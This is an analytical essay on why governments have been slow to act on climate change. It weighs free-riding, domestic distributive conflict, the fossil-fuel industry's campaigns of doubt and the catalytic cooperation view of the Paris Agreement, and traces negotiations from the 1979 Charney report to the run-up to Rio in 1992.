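Australia's climate policy, like America's, has changed with the party in power. A Labor government put a price on carbon in July 2012, and its conservative successor, which had campaigned to "axe the tax", abolished the price two years later. Little that other governments did in between explains the change. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that most climate politics is this kind of *distributive conflict*, in which a climate policy makes some groups in a country richer and others poorer, and the government does what the stronger side wants.

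They searched statistics, archives and interviews with officials for signs that governments hold back for fear of free riders, and judged the evidence weak for such an influential theory. They argue that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, with or without a treaty to restrain free riders. Finland taxed carbon in 1990, and Norway and Sweden did so in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. Inaction is weak evidence for either explanation, because a government that gave in to its coal industry and a government that was waiting for China would have the same record of inaction.

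Domestic opposition to climate policy can be hard to separate from concern about what other countries do. In 1993 Sweden's government cut the carbon tax rate for manufacturers to a quarter of the general rate, after a domestic lobby objected that they were competing with foreign firms that paid no such tax.

### Coal plants and beach houses

Suppose a law costs one coal company $1 billion and saves ten million people $200 each. The country gains $1 billion overall, but the company would still spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to stop the law, and hardly any of the ten million would give up a weekend to defend it. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a paper for the British Academy, describes fossil fuel producers in this position, who can pass the cost on to their customers or lobby to prevent it.

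Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, extend this to property that warming would destroy. Owners of "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields and coal plants, lose wealth if governments cut emissions, while owners of "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property, lose wealth if governments don't. They call this politics "existential" because wealth buys political influence, so whoever loses the assets also loses some of the power to defend what remains. The contest should become fiercer as warming and climate policy both advance.

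Jessica Green argues in *Existential Politics* that fossil fuel companies and electric utilities, which stand to lose trillions of dollars, are more powerful than the owners of green assets, who are fewer and politically weak. She criticises net-zero targets, carbon pricing and offsets for catering to the owners of fossil assets. She would use international tax, finance and trade rules to constrain those owners and to create more owners of green assets.

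Florida fits poorly with the half of the theory about beach houses. It has some of the most exposed coastal property in the world, yet in 2024 its legislature deleted most mentions of climate change from the state's energy law. Its homeowners do lobby, but mostly for sea defences and affordable insurance, which protect their own houses, rather than for emission cuts. Free riding therefore also occurs inside the country, and it weakens owners of vulnerable property much more than owners of fossil fuels, who can save an oil field by defeating a single law.

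### Do governments respond to one another?

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, objected that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested two predictions that standard free-rider models do not make, namely that governments match each other's efforts and that they do nothing unless a treaty stops free riding.

In the hundred-country example, a cut changes a country's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, so a free rider ignores their choices. If each extra cut does a little less good than the one before, a free rider cuts less when others cut more. Suppose two countries make a total cut of A. Each gets a benefit of 12A − A²/2, and a country that cuts by a bears a cost of a²/2. If the other country cuts by b, a selfish government's best choice is a = (12 − b)/2. Without a treaty each cuts by 4, which is well above zero but below the 4.8 that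 would be best for both. If one raises its cut to 6, the other drops to 3. A finding that governments act without a treaty and do not reciprocate would therefore match this model of free riding.

Aklin and Mildenberger answered this objection in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Showing that a test cannot refute a theory does not provide evidence for the theory. But the objection also implies a testable prediction, that countries do less when others do more.

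In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) tested this using the climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union passed between 1990 and 2024. In an average year, about one country in three passed at least one. When the number of laws passed elsewhere rose by 10%, a country's chance of passing one the next year rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Two indices of how strict countries' policies are, one covering 40 countries and the other about 50, moved together almost one for one.

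That counts against free riding and against the claim that governments act regardless of one another. But cheaper solar panels or a new IPCC report would also push every country's policy in the same direction at once. Melnick allowed for a separate trend in each country, but still describes the results as correlations that probe an assumption and makes no claim about cause.

American presidential elections offered a sharper test, since they suddenly change what other governments expect of a very large emitter. If countries free ride, they should have passed more laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. Melnick found a drop after 2016 that was too small to distinguish from chance, and a clear rise after 2020. After Biden's victory, a country's chance of passing a law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. However,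 the 2020 comparison uses roughly four years of data either side of the vote, and in those years governments were also coping with a pandemic and preparing new pledges for the Glasgow climate conference.

Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other. Nobody knows whether moving to clean energy will pay off. When one country spends heavily on it, another can infer that the first has grounds for optimism. That inference outweighs the temptation to leave the work to others when the second country's hopes are high compared with the risk of investing in something unproven.

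Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, tested whether countries with a larger share of the world's people charge more for carbon, as they should if free riding were the main reason for weak policy, because more of the damage falls on them. They compared carbon prices in 2020, controlled for other differences between countries, and found no support for the hypothesis. India and the United States charge little, while Sweden charges a great deal. This result is harder to reconcile with free riding than the lack of a treaty or reciprocal gesture, although carbon prices leave out subsidies and regulations, which some large countries prefer.

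Another approach is to divide the cuts pledged by the rest of the world by the cuts pledged by the United States. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* calls this the climate reciprocity ratio, and measures each pledge against a forecast of what the country would otherwise have emitted. The rest of the world emits almost nine times as much as the United States, so the ratio would be about nine even if every country cut by the same percentage for its own reasons. The ratio therefore cannot show that one pledge caused another.

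Voters seem to care less about reciprocity than diplomats do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same. More people were willing to impose economic sanctions on polluters or to shame them. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger report three experiments in ten large emitting countries. A foreign government's promise raised support for ambitious policy if it was unconditional, but not if it took the form "we will if you will", which is how free-rider theory would have governments negotiate.

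### How companies produced doubt

If opponents mainly want to protect their assets, uncertainty is useful to them whether or not they are uncertain themselves. Exxon employed its own climate scientists from the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared temperature forecasts in seven internal memos and five journal articles from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures later recorded. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on whether the test allowed for differences between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as those from academic and government models.

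The three also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect match and zero means it did no better than a forecast of no change. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72%, and those that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. In March 2000, ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science", which presented the human contribution to warming as an open question.

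The forecasts came partly from outside scientists, and Exxon published some of them, so they were hardly secret. Their accuracy also doesn't show what Exxon's managers believed. The company denies that it misled the public, and in 2019 a New York judge found that the state had not proved the narrower claim that Exxon deceived investors. But a lack of good scientists cannot explain any doubts the company had about the science.

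Exxon was also a member of the Global Climate Coalition, which American manufacturers, oil companies, carmakers and utilities set up in 1989. In 1995 the coalition's scientific advisers wrote that the basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". Their draft also explained why climate sceptics' theories were unconvincing, but the coalition left that part out of the final version and continued to promote doubt in public. In 1996 it accused Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter that had found a "discernible" human influence on the climate, of rewriting the text to hide uncertainty. He had made the changes that the IPCC's procedures required, and the panel defended him.

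Opponents did not have to win a scientific argument to do this. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute and its allies drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science. Reporters' habit of giving opposing views equal attention helped. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 articles on warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. The first view in this report treats climate harm as inherently open to dispute, but companies paid for some of that dispute. The harm was also open to dispute because carbon dioxide accumulates slowly and floods have several causes.

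Still, the coalition's money may have affected the outcome less than its critics suppose. The coalition and its allies spent about $13 million on advertisements against the Kyoto treaty, but the campaign began in September 1997, after the Senate had passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The advertisements contained little about science. In them, the groups objected that the treaty would exempt China, India and other developing countries while Americans paid higher prices. This is the free-rider argument, and a domestic lobby spent its largest budget on it. It is hard to tell from such material whether American politicians feared free riders or just found the argument convenient.

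### What separates this view from the other two

If states do little because the harm is hard to see, better evidence should gradually wear down the opposition. But if the cause is distributive conflict, owners of the threatened assets should fight harder as better evidence brings regulation closer. The attack on Santer followed the first IPCC report to detect a human influence. As certainty grew, opponents changed their arguments more than their votes. ExxonMobil now accepts that emissions cause warming and says it supports a carbon tax. In 2021 one of its lobbyists, secretly filmed by Greenpeace, called that support a "talking point" and said such a tax would not happen. The company's chief executive apologised and said the remarks did not represent its position.

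If this view is right, policy should also advance when new industries gain from it. In 1997 the German government tried to reduce the price that utilities had to pay for wind power. Turbine makers, the metalworkers' union and farmers who had put turbines on their land protested together, and the proposal failed narrowly in a parliamentary committee. Few of them were a political force before a 1990 law created the price. Similarly, chemical companies supported cutting HFCs, gases for which they were already selling substitutes.

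The American record since 2022 is less encouraging. That year Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy, and much of the investment that followed went to Republican districts. In 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of the credits. In July 2025 only two House Republicans voted against the law that ended the wind and solar credits early. Credits for batteries and nuclear power lasted longer. Green would say that there were still too few new owners. That may be right, but unless we know how many would be enough, the theory can explain any result after the fact.

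Free-rider theory implies that a treaty needs a penalty, and the domestic view implies that it matters whom the penalty hurts. The European Union's tariff threat over steel, for instance, worked by changing the balance between American interest groups. The two views are more compatible than the articles' titles imply. Lobbying can make emissions cuts politically harder, and a government may then weigh that added difficulty against its own small share of the benefit. The British Academy paper combines the views in this way, tracing a failure of cooperation between states to the costs concentrated on fossil fuel producers.

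### Producer states

Oil-exporting governments have kept the words "fossil fuels" out of climate texts for most of the UNFCCC's history. The Paris Agreement does not contain them. Near the end of the 2023 Dubai conference, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, wrote to its members urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions. A dispute over the same words prevented the joint statement in Antalya.

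Saudi Arabia's resistance to climate action is hard to describe as opposition *inside* a country. The state and its investment fund own more than 95% of Aramco, the national oil company, and oil pays for more than half of the budget. No lobby has to capture a government that already owns the asset. Saudi negotiators have behaved as ordinary bargaining would suggest, holding a stable position under successive kings and seeking compensation. They have based their claims on a clause in the UNFCCC that they and other exporters obtained in 1992, which directs members to consider the needs of economies that depend on selling fossil fuels. Asset theory explains this case well because it depends only on who owns the oil. Distributive conflict explains much less of it because that theory requires a contest between groups.

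Other producers fit the theory better. Colombia, which exports coal and oil, stopped issuing new exploration licences after Gustavo Petro won the presidency in 2022. South Africa comes closer to a test, because in 2021 rich countries offered it $8.5 billion, mostly in loans, to help it move away from coal. The president accepted, but his energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, a former leader of the mineworkers' union, kept defending coal, and in 2023 the cabinet approved plans to keep some old coal plants open for longer. Severe power cuts gave the cabinet another reason to keep them open, and the money was small compared with the cost of replacing the plants. However, the states had already agreed on payment, and the resistance that remained came from inside the government.

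## The view that the climate regime works without binding states

Some political scientists think the climate regime has partly succeeded, whereas the illegible-harm, free-riding and organised-opposition views all assume it has failed. These political scientists think critics miss the success because they are looking for a treaty with penalties. They expect a government that pledges little today to pledge more later, because the countries that moved first have made it cheaper to cut emissions.

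### How early cuts change what other countries want

The Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale has worked out this argument in most detail, in *Catalytic cooperation* (2018), a working paper that a journal published in 2020. He starts from three facts that the standard free-rider model leaves out. Cutting emissions often brings private benefits, such as cleaner air or new industries. Countries differ enormously in what a cut costs them and how much they care about the climate. Each round of cuts makes the next one cheaper. Where all three hold, some countries act for their own reasons, and their actions change what other countries want. Hale calls this *catalytic cooperation*.

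An extension of the earlier hundred-country example can show how it works. A cut costs 2.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1. In the extended version, a country that cuts also gets a private benefit, spread evenly from 0.02 for the least interested country to 2 for the most interested, and every cut lowers the cost of cutting for the rest by 0.02.

| Countries already cutting | Cost of a cut | Cutting pays if the private benefit is above | Countries that now cut |
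|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 75 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 |

No country has promised anything or faces a penalty. But the outcome depends heavily on the numbers. If each cut lowered the cost by only 0.01, the process would stop at 50 countries. Hale accepts that his theory cannot predict how far the process will go.

His best example is wind power. In the 1980s California led the world in installing turbines and bought them from Danish companies, which then got their own government interested in using them at home. Germany overtook California in 1996, and its large market helped Chinese manufacturers grow. From 1970 to 2000, California, Denmark and Germany together spent about $3.6 billion on research and subsidies for wind, while the cost of wind power fell by 85%. China and Texas were soon installing more wind power than Europe or California.

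Lower prices are only one of the ways climate action can build on itself. Every new charging station makes the next electric car more useful. Governments also copy one another's rules. China, for example, took foreign advice on emissions trading and tested the system in a few provinces first. New industries also lobby for their own survival, as German wind turbine makers did in 1997.

### Pledges without penalties

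Hale thinks the Paris Agreement suits this process well. Countries write their own pledges, so a reluctant government can start small and a keen one can pledge more than reluctant governments would accept. They renew the pledges every five years, so they can pledge more as costs fall. A binding treaty sets a minimum, and a country that finds the minimum too high may do nothing. In the example, if a treaty added 0.6 to the cost of a cut, even the keenest country would lose by going first, and the cost would never start to fall.

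That last step assumes that countries cannot cut emissions outside the treaty. In practice they can. Denmark and Germany were subsidising wind power before any treaty set emissions targets. A strict treaty might therefore attract few members without stopping countries like these from acting first.

In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Charles Sabel and David Victor argue that nobody in 1990 knew enough to write exact duties into a climate treaty. Engineers did not yet know how to run a power grid mostly on wind and sun, or how to make steel cheaply without coal, so exact duties would have demanded either what they could already do or what might prove impossible. Sabel and Victor would rather have governments and companies set provisional goals, try different methods, compare results and revise the goals. They take the Montreal Protocol as a model. Its committees of specialists worked out, use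 by use, where firms could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals, and its members granted exemptions where firms could not do so yet. But Sabel and Victor also want penalties, such as losing access to a market, for those who refuse to join in the search, and the Paris Agreement has no penalties.

Defenders of Paris add that binding terms would have driven away the largest emitters. The best evidence is the Copenhagen summit of 2009, where governments failed to agree on a full successor to Kyoto. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, reports that China had refused binding targets for years and contributed to the summit's collapse. The United States would not accept limits that did not also bind China. Both could accept a short political text under which countries listed their own pledges. Paris followed this pattern, and every major emitter made a commitment.

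The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, so the flexible terms attracted it only under presidents who already wanted to join. Hale replies that its departure did not spread. After President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, every other major emitter reaffirmed its commitment. Hale's explanation is that countries pledge what they would do anyway, so one country's defection gives the others no reason to follow. But if the pledges only record existing plans, the agreement can be stable and still change very little, and its effect has to come from something other than the pledges, such as cheaper technology, shared experience or pressure on governments at home.

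### What has improved since 2015

Clean technology has become much cheaper. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants has fallen by about 90% since 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024*. BloombergNEF's yearly survey found that battery packs cost $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $1,000 in 2010. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that renewable capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected at the time of the Paris Agreement, and that coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than they expected. China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*.

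Governments have also learned something about which policies work. Stechemesser, Koch, Mark and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. They searched the emissions records of each country's main sectors for sudden drops that similar countries did not share, then checked which policies the government had introduced around that time. They found 63 successful cases, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Subsidies and bans rarely produced a large drop alone, but they did better in combination, particularly with a carbon tax or another price on carbon. Britain, for example, put a minimum price on carbon in electricity while supporting renewables and planning to close its coal plants.

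Sabel and Victor could fairly cite this as a record of many experiments and a few successes that other governments can now copy. It also suggests that most climate policies have little effect in the short term. But the method cannot detect policies that work gradually, or benefits that spread abroad. For example, German subsidies made solar panels cheaper everywhere. A comparison between Germany and its neighbours would miss that effect, which is the one that matters most to Hale.

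Projections of warming by 2100 have fallen too, though estimates of the drop vary. The Climate Action Tracker, run by two research institutes, estimated in 2015 that existing policies would lead to 3.6°C. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) puts the figure at about 2.6°C. UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from between 3 and 3.5°C at the time of Paris to 2.8°C, PBL notes. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller change. They now expect annual emissions to fall by 64% over the rest of the century, whereas earlier projections showed them roughly flat, but their estimate of warming has dropped by only 0.2°C, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?*.

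Different starting points probably explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues extrapolate from past trends, so their earlier projection already assumed that economies would keep getting cleaner. The tracker counts the policies in force, so progress that governments had not yet legislated for in 2015 later appears as improvement. Jiang and colleagues' paper, *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, also explains why cleaner economies have not brought emissions down. Carbon dioxide per unit of economic output has fallen by 25% since the agreement, but total emissions have risen by 5.6%, which implies that the world economy grew by about 40%.

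### How much of the improvement is owed to Paris

The tracker concludes that "the Paris Agreement works". Common Dreams (2025) reported that Niklas Höhne, one of the tracker's leading scientists, credited the agreement with the one-degree fall. According to Carbon Brief, UNEP called the agreement's role "pivotal". These judgments rest on before-and-after comparisons, and several other things changed over the same ten years.

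Changes in the method of calculation accounted for part of the improvement in UNEP's 2025 warming projections. The Climate Action Tracker's figure for current policies went back up to 2.7°C in November 2026, and its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) attributes the rise mostly to updated historical data and refined projections. That explanation is reasonable, but if revisions can add a tenth of a degree in one year, they may also account for some of the earlier fall.

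Industrial policy is a stronger rival explanation for the progress credited to the Paris Agreement. Before the agreement existed, the price of solar cells had dropped by 75% between 2010 and 2015, and wind turbines had become 30 to 45% cheaper. China named electric vehicles a strategic industry in 2010 and introduced a national guaranteed price for solar power in 2011, when its manufacturers needed buyers at home. It wanted exports, cleaner cities and less imported oil. This history is consistent with Hale's claim that early action lowers later costs, which does not depend on any treaty, but it contradicts the claim that Paris started the process.

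Binding law may have contributed to the growth of solar power. In 2009 the European Union gave each member state a legally binding target for renewable energy, which the EU's courts could enforce. Germany's solar boom of 2010 to 2012, which greatly helped Chinese factories expand, took place under that law, although Germany's own subsidies predated it.

The timing of progress also weakens the defenders' case. The tracker's projected warming fell by about a degree in the first five years after Paris and then stopped improving around 2020, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*. Governments submitted their second and third rounds of pledges during the years without progress, when any effect of repeated pledging on ambition should have appeared. Climate Analytics (2025), one of the tracker's two institutes, maintains that Paris "bent the curve" but admits that progress has since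 stalled.

Some evidence suggests that the schedule matters. In late 2020, when new pledges were due, the EU raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut to at least 55%, and China, Japan and South Korea all announced dates for reaching carbon neutrality. They might have done this anyway as part of their pandemic recovery plans, but a common deadline would help explain why so many chose the same few months. Most of these targets are distant, so they lower projections based on promises much more than projections based on policy.

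To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare today's world with one in which governments had never adopted the Paris Agreement. This is harder than comparing today's world with one in which the policies of 2015 had stayed unchanged. Researchers would first run the 2015 data and the latest data through the same model, so that revisions cancel out. They would then estimate what solar panels and batteries would have cost given the subsidies and factories already planned in 2015. The remaining difference would be the effect of later policies, and researchers would have to establish which of those policies governments adopted because of the agreement.

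That final step is the hardest. Kyoto left most countries without targets, so economists could use them as a comparison group. Nearly every country joined Paris, which leaves almost no such group. Researchers could look for chance differences in timing, such as an election just before a pledge was due, or compare countries that rely heavily on climate finance with countries that do not. But every country can buy cheaper solar panels, so if Paris lowered their price, any comparison between countries would understate its effect.

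### The setback of 2026

Defenders of the regime see this year's worse UNEP projection as a small setback, mostly confined to one country. The Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C to its own projection based on pledges and long-term targets. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) that the United States accounted for 70% of the increase among countries whose emissions rose in 2025, while every other large economy cut its emissions or slowed their growth. This fits Hale's prediction that one country's exit would not lead others to leave, although the tracker says that Canada and New Zealand are also rolling back their policies.

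They also point out that projections lag behind markets. Clean sources met all of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, and according to the tracker, emissions could be close to a peak and then fall much faster than it had expected. Early estimates suggest that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels fell by 0.4% in 2026, but LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* attributes this partly to the conflict with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Expensive oil gives importers another private reason to switch to clean energy, as in Hale's theory, but that reason does not come from climate diplomacy.

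Hale is more cautious than some who rely on him. In *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration*, he concedes that the agreement has no means of coercing laggards, and he expects fossil fuel industries to fight harder as they lose ground. His 2018 paper describes what might follow if most countries switched to clean energy while a few oil producers refused. The majority would then have good reason to form a club and put carbon tariffs on the rest. These would be penalties of the kind Nordhaus proposes, introduced once the club had enough members to make them effective.

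## Was a binding agreement within reach between 1979 and 1992?

All four views are meant to explain what stops governments from acting, and the years from 1979 to 1992 are a fair period on which to compare them. By the end of that period scientists were sure enough of the danger for ministers to meet about it, hardly anyone could point to any damage, and the companies that later fought climate policy had only begun to organise. In *Losing Earth*, which filled an entire issue of The New York Times Magazine in 2018, Nathaniel Rich argued that people already knew everything they needed to know and that nothing had stood in their way "except ourselves". His critics blamed particular people and companies. The negotiating record partly supports both, but it suggests the agreement governments nearly reached was much weaker than either side implies.

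### From an estimate to a target, 1979–1988

In July 1979 about ten climate scientists, led by Jule Charney of MIT, met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to judge how much weight policymakers should give to the new computer models of the atmosphere. Their report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C (Monash Lens, *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change*). That range came from two main sets of model results, one near 2°C and the other near 4°C, with another half a degree allowed at each end. The scientists also warned that the oceans could delay the warming for decades, so a government that waited to see it might wait too long.

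The estimate has held up well, and the IPCC's best estimate is still 3°C. But the Charney group did not try to work out how the warming would affect any particular country or what it would cost to avoid. Sierra Club's *Why We Didn’t Act on Climate When We Had the Chance* quotes Rich's claim that "Nearly everything we understand about global warming was understood in 1979". That is roughly true of the basic physics, but not of the evidence that warming had begun. In 1990 the IPCC still could not attribute the warming to people.

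The first attempt to turn the science into American policy came in October 1980, when officials, scientists, an Exxon researcher and the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance met for three days at a Florida hotel, according to the Pulitzer Center's summary of Rich's article. Thomas Waltz, an economist from the National Climate Program, opened by asking "Do we care?", meaning how much the country valued the future. The New Republic notes that the participants went home without agreeing on any proposals.

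In 1983 two official reports drew opposite conclusions from much the same physics. The National Research Council's *Changing Climate* started from Charney's estimate and advised more research before any move away from fossil fuels. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that even a worldwide ban on coal by 2000 would delay a 2°C rise by only about fifteen years. In *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, Hecht and Tirpak, two EPA officials who took part in the later negotiations, compared the council's advice to a flashing yellow light and their own agency's to a flashing red one.

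The question became urgent in October 1985 at a conference in Villach, Austria, where scientists added up the effects of methane, nitrous oxide and other trace gases. They concluded that the combined effect would equal a doubling of carbon dioxide by about 2030, decades earlier than expected from carbon dioxide alone. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, wrote to the US Secretary of State urging action, but American agencies could not agree on a reply. The Department of Energy thought the Villach report inadequate because government officials had not written it, while the EPA and the State Department favoured a treaty. They settled on proposing a government-run scientific assessment, which became the IPCC. According to Hecht and Tirpak, who attended the discussions, some agencies supported the idea as a way to "buy time". If so, the tactic failed, because the panel's 1990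 report prompted the UN to open treaty negotiations.

In the summer of 1988 the American Midwest had its worst drought in fifty years. On 23 June James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance and that the build-up of greenhouse gases had caused it. A few days later, at a conference in Toronto, scientists and officials called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The participants were not negotiating for their governments, and the United States, which had at first refused to attend, distanced itself from the result. But the Toronto target gave diplomats a number and a date to argue about. The drought was far from proof of warming, but it helped make the subject political within a few weeks, as one would expect from Weber's work on experience and worry.

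### The White House dispute of 1989

According to The Irish Times' *The White House effect* (2025), George H. W. Bush told a Michigan crowd while running for president that year that the environment was "not a liberal or a conservative thing". He also promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Once he was in office, his advisers could not agree on what that meant.

Secretary of State James Baker and William Reilly, the head of the EPA, wanted a treaty. Baker told an IPCC meeting at the end of January 1989 that "time will not make the problem go away", but he soon withdrew from the issue because of a possible conflict of interest. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff and an engineer by training, distrusted the climate models. Richard Darman, the budget director, and Michael Boskin, the president's chief economist, worried mainly about the cost.

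Sununu lost the first dispute over treaty talks. By May the United States was the only major Western economy opposing formal negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Agrees to Negotiations on Global Warming*. The White House had just ordered Hansen to change his testimony to another Senate hearing so that it would not imply "that there is unanimity within the government on this issue". Senators from both parties attacked the administration's position that week, according to the same newspaper's *U.S. to Host Global Warming Workshop*. Sununu then cabled the American delegates at a UN meeting in Geneva and told them to support preparations for a treaty.

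Agreeing to talk did not commit the administration to any particular treaty. Reilly later recalled that when he briefed the cabinet before a summit in Paris that July, Sununu called the climate models fundamentally flawed and Boskin warned that a climate treaty would amount to betting the economy. His account comes from a lecture five years later and gives only one side, but it matches what Sununu and Boskin were arguing elsewhere. White House officials were also reading a report by the Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, which advised against any policy response until better computer models arrived in three to five years.

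Even the officials who wanted a treaty did not want one with targets. In a memorandum from August 1989 (National Security Archive, 2026), William Nitze of the State Department proposed copying the Vienna Convention on ozone, which had set out general principles and left liability, money and enforcement for later. "Protecting the climate per se is not our objective", he wrote, since the purpose was to protect people's welfare from the effects of climate change.

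The next argument was about a conference of environment ministers that the Dutch government was hosting in Noordwijk in November. At a meeting of the Domestic Policy Council, probably the one that the George H. W. Bush Presidential Library lists for 20 October, Reilly proposed discussing a goal of stabilisation by the end of the century and inviting other countries to begin treaty talks in the United States. Sununu and the president's science adviser, Allan Bromley, opposed him, and only the State Department took his side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Under a Cloud*. They even discussed whether Reilly should go to Noordwijk. Forty Democratic senators wrote to Bush to protest, and Reilly did go, but Bromley accompanied him.

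### How the date disappeared at Noordwijk

The ministers at Noordwijk considered freezing carbon dioxide emissions at then-current levels by 2000 and then cutting them by 20% by 2005. UPI (1989) reported that the United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union refused to accept either goal. Reilly said publicly that his government supported a freeze "in principle" but had not worked out the cost, and that a freeze would require American cars to at least double their fuel efficiency. Britain said scientists had not yet proved a direct link between emissions and changes in the climate. Japan argued that it was already ahead of the others and should not be grouped with them.

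UPI gave no reason for the Soviet refusal. The country's leading climatologist, Mikhail Budyko, believed that warming would help Russian farming and said that government efforts to cut emissions "would be a crime against humanity". Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, says Sununu had pressed the American delegate to make the conference drop the freeze.

In the final text, which the Dutch government circulated in the United Nations' *Protection of Global Climate for Present and Future Generations of Mankind* (1989), all the industrialised countries agreed to stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible", at levels that the IPCC and a conference in Geneva would consider the following year. The drafters kept the target date of 2000 only as an opinion, writing that a freeze by then was necessary "in the view of many industrialized nations".

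That wording let everyone claim success. On the same day the White House (1989) announced that the United States had joined more than 70 countries in agreeing to stabilise emissions, and praised its own leadership. The following March a British member of parliament asked what the government had done to stabilise emissions by 2000, as the declaration required. Chris Patten, the environment secretary, replied that the basis for stabilisation first had to be considered in the light of the IPCC's report, according to Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record.

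The ministers at Noordwijk in November 1989 were drafting a political declaration, not the "binding emissions reduction agreement" that The New Republic's account says the world came close to. A date in the declaration would have had no legal force, and governments had not yet begun to negotiate a treaty. Nor would a freeze on emissions have stopped warming. The ministers themselves wrote that stabilising the *concentration* of greenhouse gases might require cutting global emissions by more than half. At most, Sununu prevented a promise to freeze emissions by a set date. That promise might still have mattered, because if all the rich countries had made it, it would have been hard to leave out of the treaty two years later.

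### From Geneva to Rio

The IPCC delivered its first assessment in 1990, after a final meeting where oil exporters insisted on adding the word "safe" wherever the text mentioned nuclear power or energy efficiency. Ministers from 137 states then met in Geneva that autumn. They argued over whether to set targets or even name carbon dioxide, and the declaration they adopted contained no agreed targets, according to the UNFCCC's *The Second World Climate Conference*. In December the UN General Assembly set up a committee to write a treaty in time for the June 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro.

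European governments wanted specific commitments and had announced some of their own. Germany promised to cut carbon dioxide by 25 to 30% from 1987 levels by 2005, Britain to return to 1990 levels by the same year, and France to hold emissions to two tonnes of carbon per person. These pledges were less costly than they sound. Germany had just absorbed the East, whose inefficient factories were closing. Hecht and Tirpak suspect that for many European ministers the targets were a way to show leadership and embarrass the Americans. Their account is American, but the Europeans' behaviour partly supports it. The European Community planned a tax on carbon and energy, then made it conditional on similar measures by its main competitors, and never adopted it.

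The American delegation insisted on voluntary measures that would be worth taking even if warming turned out to be harmless, a policy it called "no regrets". It also wanted to count all greenhouse gases together, so that a country could offset its carbon dioxide with cuts in other gases. In 1991 Britain proposed that Europe accept most of that method of counting if the United States accepted targets phased in gradually, but the Americans refused.

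Estimates of the cost of cutting emissions differed widely. In 1990 the president's economists put it at between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion up to 2100. In 1991 Congress's research office thought the United States could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a gradual carbon tax would cost 1 to 2% of national income. In April 1992 the administration's own analysts found that existing programmes would bring American emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6% of the 1990 level. The Europeans assumed that this would end the argument, but senior White House officials still refused a binding target. If faster growth or cheaper oil pushed emissions up, the target would force them to adopt policies whose cost they could not foresee.

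Bush had declined to say whether he would go to Rio until he saw a treaty he could sign. Michael Howard, Britain's new environment secretary, flew to Washington in April, and British negotiators drafted a compromise at the State Department. Bush telephoned other leaders to recommend it. Canada, Australia and France supported it as the best way to get him to Rio, and many European governments accepted it reluctantly.

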